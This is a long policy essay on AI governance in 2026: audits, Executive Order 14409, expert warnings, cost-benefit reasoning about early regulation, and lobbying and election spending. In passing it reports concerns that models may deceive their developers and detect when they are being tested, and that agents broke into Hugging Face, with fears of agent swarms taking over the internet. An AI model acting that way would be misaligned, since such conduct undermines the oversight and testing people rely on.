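The reliability of an audit depends heavily on who pays for it. An auditor hired by a developer has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. Rules like those in Illinois forbid tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but they do not remove this incentive, because the company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year.

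An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied pollution audits that factories had arranged and paid for themselves. For a random half of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

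A fund like this would be affordable for frontier models. Ten developers paying $5 million each would raise $50 million a year, five times CAISI's current budget. Measurement is harder. An inspector can put a probe into a chimney and repeat the reading, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developer. Few people are able to investigate this, and many of them have worked, or hope to work, for the companies they would audit. Auditors can extend the reach of a capable public office but can't replace it, because someone in government would still need to be able to tell a good auditor from a bad one before granting a licence.

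### Better pay

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI should attract them for "tours of duty". A Senate bill from February would give federal agencies more freedom to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would also require audits of temporary fellows.

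Higher salaries would cost little compared with the harm they might help prevent. Paying 100 specialists an extra $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which is more than the administration's whole request for CAISI but less than 0.004% of the industry's capital spending. Even then, the government would not match the best private offers. Many of the British institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions because they thought the work was important, so good researchers do not always need a market salary, but they do need to expect that the job will last and that someone will use their results. Burns's removal after four days and the pause in publication probably discouraged such people more than the pay scale did.

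Short tours of duty create a conflict of interest, because an official who plans to return to a company may hesitate to anger it. Governments can limit this with waiting periods and rules on shareholdings. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. But strict rules shrink an already small pool of candidates. The White House treated past work for Anthropic as disqualifying, and a government that did the same for every developer would exclude many of the people best able to test the models.

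### Access to internal models

A legal right to examine unreleased models would most directly narrow the gap between what companies and governments know, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal training and testing. The EU has gone furthest toward establishing such a right, though lawyers still dispute how much its rules apply to research. In the United States, government access to models before release depends on agreements that either side can end.

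Developers reasonably object that each additional person with access to a model's weights gives thieves another possible way to steal them, and that a model without its safeguards is a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Testing on the developer's own computers or at a secure government site, like the one used for the nuclear tests, would reduce this risk. The law could also limit the most intrusive access to a few models and a few named officials.

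Officials would also have to know which models to ask for. The EU's notification requirement helps, as Biden's short-lived reporting requirement did in the United States. California has no equivalent, so a company there can train a frontier model without telling the state beforehand.

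## How do expert warnings and incidents turn into policy?

Governments have often acted on expert warnings about advanced AI only after an event prompted them to. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules on his first day back in office. In June 2026, he signed an order setting up government reviews of frontier models, eight weeks after Anthropic announced a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. Scientists had been asking for checks on such models for more than three years.

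### Two accounts of how agendas change

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an influential explanation of why good advice can go unused for years. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the US federal government, argues that three things develop largely separately: the problems officials worry about, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Policy changes when somebody brings all three together, and the opportunities to do so are usually short.

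On this account, a warning identifies a problem but doesn't provide a policy to address it. If no one has drafted a measure, officials make speeches until they turn to other issues. They tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready when they get a chance to act, even if it was written for a different problem.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how agendas shift after "focusing events", which are rare, sudden and harmful (or nearly so), and which the public and officials learn about at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is a classic case. Congress had argued for years over who should pay for oil spills, and it passed a law the year after. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found a related pattern, in which bursts of activity break up long periods of little change because officials can attend to only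 a few subjects at once.

For AI, this research predicts years of quiet followed by several measures within a few months, each resembling the latest incident. It also predicts that incidents the public doesn't see will change little. This is a problem with AI because a hacked server gives television little to show, and the developer often finds out first. For instance, Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days late.

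Both accounts are easier to apply after a law has passed or failed than before. An analyst can always say that an opening existed if the law passed, or that the political mood was wrong if it failed. The accounts are still useful as a list of what to look for.

### Mythos and the order Trump didn't sign

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, the company withheld the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million cybersecurity coalition. Selected technology companies and banks could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before criminals had anything comparable.

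Nobody had been hurt, but the announcement alarmed people who had shown little interest in AI safety. Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris in 2025 that countries would win the future of AI by building, not by worrying about safety. *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'* (Gokmen, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in April, after a White House briefing, Vance warned the heads of the leading AI companies that such models could enable cyberattacks local governments were unprepared for. Officials asked Anthropic to pause its plans to give more infrastructure operators access.

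By early May the administration was discussing a government review of AI models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* called this a reversal for an administration that had presented itself as a champion of deregulation for the industry. Officials disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests.

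They settled on a voluntary scheme in which a company could give security agencies its most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that the government could find dangerous abilities and prepare defences. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support. Other companies wanted 14 days, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

The longer window would also have been harder on the testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each had gone through a full 90-day review, the government would have had about six models to test at any one time, compared with about two under a 30-day review.

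The White House invited company heads to a ceremony on 21 May for the signing of an executive order on AI. Trump postponed it about three hours before it was due to start, when some of them were already flying in. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had called Trump that morning. Officials had briefed Sacks on the draft earlier in the week, and he had indicated that he would not oppose it. According to Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which cites a Washington Post report, Sacks now objected that companies would feel obliged to get clearance whatever the text said, that reviews might delay even small updates, and that a future president could use the scheme against the industry.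 Officials replied that the scheme covered only frontier models, and that a future president could write a new order anyway.

Sacks's first objection was the strongest. Without any formal rule, the White House had already kept Anthropic from widening access to Mythos, so a company had good reason to doubt that it could refuse a "voluntary" request. But cancelling the order did not remove that pressure. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the cancellation left the government making demands case by case through back channels, with no settled procedure a company could rely on.

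It is less clear who else influenced Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026), Musk said he spoke with Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. A source told Axios that the main reason Trump didn't sign was that he "just hates regulation". If so, the calls may have confirmed a decision he was already inclined to make.

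In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposal were both ready on 21 May, but the politics failed, despite support for testing on Trump's own side. That week more than 60 Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to make tests compulsory. In a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns on AI risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution. A bill in Congress is harder to pass than an executive order, but it is also harder to stop quickly, because an order needs only one signature and a single persuasive call can prevent it.

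### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, twelve days after calling off the ceremony. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* describes it as a compromise reached after debate inside the administration. The most visible change was the cut from 90 days to 30. The promise not to create a licensing system was already in the draft, in almost the same words.

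Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must protect their networks better, and the Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The Justice Department must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

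Section 3, on frontier models, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's electronic intelligence agency) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified tests for hacking ability. They must also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.

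The government uses the label to decide which models to ask for, but the label imposes no duties. A developer can ask whether a model qualifies and can then give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early so they can strengthen their systems.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when a developer plans to release the model to those other partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If partners get a model on 1 September and the public gets it on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 August, about three months before the public. For a model released in stages, the final order may therefore give officials nearly as much time as the draft would have.

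The tests cover only cyber abilities. They would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen unless it was also strong at hacking. This fits the research on focusing events quite well, since officials wrote an order about hacking after Mythos's hacking frightened them.

Secrecy protects the government's own methods, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests publishing the criteria for trusted partners and having the models assessed by research centres that already do classified work for the Defense Department. Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) adds that the executive order does not require even an unclassified summary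 for Congress.

Finally, by its own terms, Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials kept their powers under other laws, however, and soon used them. In late June, after a government block on Mythos, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let companies and agencies have the model, saying he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). A company that needs a cabinet secretary's permission to supply its model is in much the same position as one that needs a licence.

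### What has been carried out

The government carried out some of the order quickly. On 10 June CISA issued a directive telling civilian agencies not to rely mainly on fixed severity scores when handling software flaws. This is probably the order's firmest result so far, because agencies have to obey it. The clearinghouse started from a weaker position. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

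Officials also finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and arranged to brief companies on it three days later, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order had directed them to design it "with AI developers". But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

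The framework was still confidential on 10 September. By then OpenAI had submitted an important model, Astra, for review, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell whether the review had led OpenAI to change anything.

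### Earlier warnings

The Mythos warning was unusual because a company issued it about its own product and held the product back. Most earlier warnings were open letters and reports.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, but the laboratories didn't pause. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

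The White House commitments followed in July, Biden's order in October and the Bletchley summit in November. The statement was probably only part of the reason, since ChatGPT had already made AI hard for governments to ignore. But governments could respond to it more easily than to the March letter, which called for a pause they had no ready way to enforce. The May statement named a priority without specifying measures, so officials could use tools they already had, such as the US Defense Production Act of 1950.

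The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. About a hundred experts review the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well safeguards work. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gives officials in different countries a common account of the evidence, including where scientists disagree, but doesn't recommend particular laws.

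This restraint makes the report easier for governments with opposing policies to accept, but it also means the report describes the problem without proposing what to do about it. The Paris summit took place soon after the first edition and still turned to investment. Timing is also difficult for a report of this size. The second edition appeared two months before Mythos, and the experts cannot easily keep up with new models, even though they publish shorter updates between editions.

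### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Their warning was fairly specific, but it produced no visible federal response that summer.

On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed. The posts spread widely, and reporters asked Trump about them. He said he was not concerned about the pace of progress, only about failing to win, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’: Trump rebuffs rising alarm over AI dangers* (2026). An industry source told the newspaper that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent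 and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried, and that most of the administration favoured faster development.

Company leaders then added their own warnings. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Altman agreed that slowing down was worth the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination.

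Trump's answers over the next few days were inconsistent. On 13 September he said "We could put guardrails", but complained that "very negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, according to Reuters' *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*.

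He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Sacks had given one answer in 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that suited it. A company may also gain from telling customers that its product is extraordinarily powerful. This suspicion fits Coxon's warning less well, because he gave up a job to make it. Some people who play down the risks also have a commercial interest. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Trump's best-known ally in the dispute, has called the risks overblown, and his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

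By the end of the month Trump had accepted that the companies should make some kind of commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", based on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg had reportedly suggested the idea at a state dinner for President Xi on 24 September and then drafted the text himself. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan's (2026) *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

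Kingdon's account fits this episode well. The warnings created an opening, and the person with a text ready ran a company that it would cover. Other ideas had made less progress inside the administration. For example, a draft order for an industry body that would regulate its own members stalled after officials circulated it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

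On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump did not say what powers the group would have. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Clayton said the group would review current law and consider what Congress might do, but he also said that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

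Trump's language on AI regulation softened more than his policy. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. But two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed any form of robust regulation, Bloomberg reported.

At a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can at least check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But each company will choose its own auditor, and the White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline.

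### How Chinese scientists reach the leadership

Chinese scientists rely less on public appeals. The Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi Jinping then speaks. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured on AI in April 2025. Xi told the session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

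Other scientists advise ministries, sit on the committees that write technical standards, or send reports through the national academies. A few also join the international debate. Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety network, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* with Bengio and Hinton about extreme risks from AI. A few weeks later Xi sent Yao a personal letter praising his teaching and research. The letter was not about AI risk, but few American scientists who signed the article could expect that kind of attention from their president.

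This route can work without a public campaign or a disaster. TC260, the standards committee, wrote about AI escaping human control in September 2024, well before the break-ins of 2026. But the route is weaker when officials don't want to listen. A Chinese researcher could hardly resign and then press the government on national television, as Coxon did on NBC, and outsiders rarely learn what advice the leadership has rejected.

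The two countries were more alike on binding rules. China began work on a compulsory standard for AI agents only after the agent OpenClaw had spread across the country and worried several ministries. Scientists had got the risk into official guidance earlier in China than in the United States, but a visible event still seems to have helped move China from guidance towards binding rules.

### The evidence dilemma

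The International AI Safety Report calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may adopt a rule that proves useless or harmful. If it waits for strong evidence, the harm may occur before it acts. AI makes this worse because a new ability can appear within months, while researchers may need years to find out how people use it.

A simple rule helps to show what the disagreement is about. A government should act if

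*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the measure, *s* is the share of the harm that the measure would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the measure, including any benefits that it delays.

Suppose a testing law would cost $2 billion and prevent a tenth of the harm from a possible $1 trillion disaster. It is worth adopting if the probability of the disaster is above

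$2 billion ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 2%.

Two experts may agree about how the law works and what it costs but disagree about whether to support it. An expert who puts the probability of harm at 10% expects the law to prevent $10 billion of harm and supports it, while one who puts the probability at 0.1% expects it to prevent $100 million and opposes it.

Estimates of the extinction risk from AI differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among people with a strong record of forecasting other events was 0.38%. Neither group had past cases to check its estimate against.

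Experts also disagree about how much harm a policy would prevent. If the testing law would prevent only a hundredth of the harm, the risk needed to justify it rises from 2% to 20%, and the expert who believes in a 10% risk should oppose it too. So someone can be very worried about AI and still think a particular bill is a waste of money.

The rule also becomes hard to use when *H* is enormous. If the harm is human extinction, even the lower estimate of 0.38% would justify almost any measure with a reasonable chance of working. Sceptics object that anyone could justify anything this way by naming a large enough disaster. The same objection applies when Clayton, on the other side, warns about not being first, because he is adding a very large and uncertain harm to *C* and has no better way of measuring it.

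### The best case for waiting

The best argument for waiting does not depend on thinking that the risk is small. It is that evidence improves, and a government that waits can avoid paying for rules it turns out not to need. Take an adviser who puts the probability of the disaster at 4%. Acting now is worth

0.04 × $100 billion − $2 billion = $2 billion.

Now suppose that a year of research would show for certain whether the disaster is coming, and that nothing will go wrong in the meantime. The government would then pay for the law only if it needed it, so waiting is worth

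0.04 × ($100 billion − $2 billion) = $3.92 billion.

Waiting is nearly twice as good, even for someone who already thinks the law is worth its cost. Waiting would remain better unless a coming disaster had roughly an even chance of striking during that year.

This argument has some historical support. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. A law based on GPT-2 would have regulated the wrong abilities. False alarms also make officials less likely to listen to the next warning.

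The calculation is weak because it assumes that a year of waiting would settle the matter. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so another year of good results might be weak evidence of safety. Governments also need time to turn evidence into a working law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. The calculation should therefore include the time needed to learn about the danger and the time needed to pass a law, hire staff and make companies comply. If that takes five or six years rather than one, the harm is much more likely to come first.

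A government that waits may also end up acting in a panic. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that after a major AI cyberattack, the United States would have to rely on whatever response a White House under immense political pressure could put together quickly. People who oppose a careful, limited rule now could get a much broader one later.

Some measures are worth adopting even if the estimated risk is fairly low, because they cost little and improve the evidence. If a reporting duty cost $100 million and prevented 1% of the damage from the same disaster, it would be worthwhile if the disaster's probability were above 1%. Legislators could also pass a stricter rule now that takes effect only when tests find a specified ability, as many companies' safety frameworks already do. Such a rule would cost little until then and would shorten the delay once the evidence arrived. But legislators would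 have to choose the right ability in advance and assign the testing to someone whose results both sides would accept.

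## Who gains and who pays at home when rules tighten?

A strict safety law would cost a few AI companies a great deal and, if it worked, make everyone else slightly safer. In the United States, the companies have usually had the advantage in disputes over such laws. That advantage shrank in 2026, when a campaign group that wants stricter rules spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections and most voters said AI would do more harm than good. European companies won a delay for the rules on high-risk uses of AI, but enforcement of the rules for frontier models began on time. In China, the main conflict is inside the state, which wants AI in every industry but worries about jobs and public order.

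### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with much at stake often beats a large group whose members each have little. A successful campaign benefits everyone in the group, including those who didn't contribute. Each member is therefore tempted to let the others contribute, especially in a large group, where one contribution makes almost no difference.

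Suppose a safety law would cost each of five developers $200 million a year, and would spare each of 260 million adults an average of $10 a year in expected harm. The country would gain $2.6 billion and lose $1 billion, so the law is worth passing. But a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by 30 percentage points. A single developer could expect to save

0.3 × $200 million = $60 million

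in the first year alone. It would make sense for that company to pay for the whole campaign, even though its four rivals would benefit for free. A citizen has only $3 at stake in the same fight, and a $3 donation would change nothing.

Olson argued that large groups usually get people to contribute by offering members something that outsiders can't have, such as a trade union's insurance. A safety group has little like this to offer, because any protection it wins against cyberattacks would also benefit non-members. People also give money because they believe in a cause, and Olson accepted that his theory was less useful for explaining groups that rely on such support.

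Laws that burden a few companies for everyone's benefit sometimes pass. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that such laws need a politician or campaigner to take up the cause, often after a scandal. Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, who sponsored their states' frontier AI laws, fit this description.

Stricter rules could also harm the public by delaying a medicine or slowing improvements to software. Few people notice such delays. The pollster David Byler said in Mountain Media News' *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) that someone in an ordinary job sees no real downside to regulating AI. If Byler is right, citizens have as little reason to organise against a bad rule as for a good one.

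### The veto of SB 1047

Wiener's first attempt at a frontier law, SB 1047, reached the governor in 2024 but did not become law. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

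If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under the law California passed a year later.

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. So did the researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, partly because they feared it would discourage developers from releasing open-weight models. Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress also objected.

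Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and Wiener made several, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

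Newsom's argument about small models is reasonable, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also singles out the largest models and companies. The two bills differ much more in what they demanded. SB 53 doesn't ban unreasonably dangerous releases, and its fines are much smaller. So Newsom probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about which models they covered. He may also have changed his mind. After the veto, he asked a group of experts, including Li, to study the subject, and their report influenced SB 53.

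The companies lost in the legislature, where they had to persuade dozens of people, but won once the decision passed to one person. The same thing happened in May 2026, when President Trump put off signing his order on frontier models.

### Lobbying in Washington

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, or $5.79 million in total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The total is inexact because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which found that spending was 61% higher than a year earlier.

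Older technology companies have spent this much on lobbying for years. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised, but not what it asked for. OpenAI's list included cybersecurity tests for frontier models and antitrust protection for companies that share information with rivals. That protection could help developers agree on safeguards without fear of a lawsuit, but it could also help them limit competition. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks companies have lobbied for government support as much as against regulation.

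### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterms. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws, while Public First wants stricter regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reported their spending and results shortly after the election.

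| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because the group backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First backed fewer candidates and spent more on each.

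Leading the Future and Public First clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. WYSU (2026) reported that AI and technology groups together spent more than $29 million on the race.

The victory hurt the industry in other ways. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned donation of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the group. Both networks then largely stayed out of close races. They had put $50.7 million into primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (hrnews1, 2026).

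Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The election figures contradict this, but they are consistent with Olson's argument because the pro-safety money also came from a small group. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The broader public, whose members are each only slightly affected, relied on a rich sponsor that could withdraw its support, rather than organising itself.

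Anthropic's motives are hard to establish. Its founders have warned about AI risk for years, but the company might also gain from rules that it already follows and some rivals don't. *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, still worried after the election that the top AI companies would shape regulation to suit themselves.

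Both networks were small compared with individual donors and other industries. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $166 million.

### What Americans want

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

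In a Gallup poll published in September 2025, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This question is more useful than most because it includes a drawback. But it is easier to support keeping rules in general than to support a particular law that might delay a product people like.

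Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults in mid-September 2026. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). A politician could cite the poll to support either tighter rules or faster development.

The wording of a poll question can reverse the result. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 65% of Californians in favour of SB 1047 when it described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken precautions. A poll by the California Chamber of Commerce that month found 28% in favour. It described a new state agency that could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, and added that some people expected companies to leave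 the state. The reference to small start-ups was particularly misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Few respondents probably knew enough about the bill to correct either description.

Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 3,554 adults in July 2026, 51% said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and neither party's share reached 25%. This gives both parties an opening, but it also means that many politicians have no established position to defend and little to lose by waiting.

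### Did AI decide votes?

Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres and large technology companies, won both houses of Congress in November. Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 of them against the industry. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute said the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

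Polls support very different conclusions about who gains and who loses at home when rules tighten, mainly because pollsters asked different questions. The table draws on the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), Trish's *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026), and work by Daniller and colleagues.

| What the poll asked voters | Result |
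|---|---|
| How much AI and data centres affected their vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | 56% said they were a major or crucial factor |
| The most important issue in their vote (New York Times/Siena, October) | Under 1% named AI and data centres |
| To rank 11 issues (Gallup) | AI and data centres came 10th |
| The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss (Pew, 2,779 registered voters, July) | Under 4% named AI |

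A voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about prices. The exit poll also doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote. Trish notes that about two-thirds of the people who called data centres a major or crucial factor were Democrats, and most of them would probably have voted for a Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their own area but voted mainly for Republican candidates.

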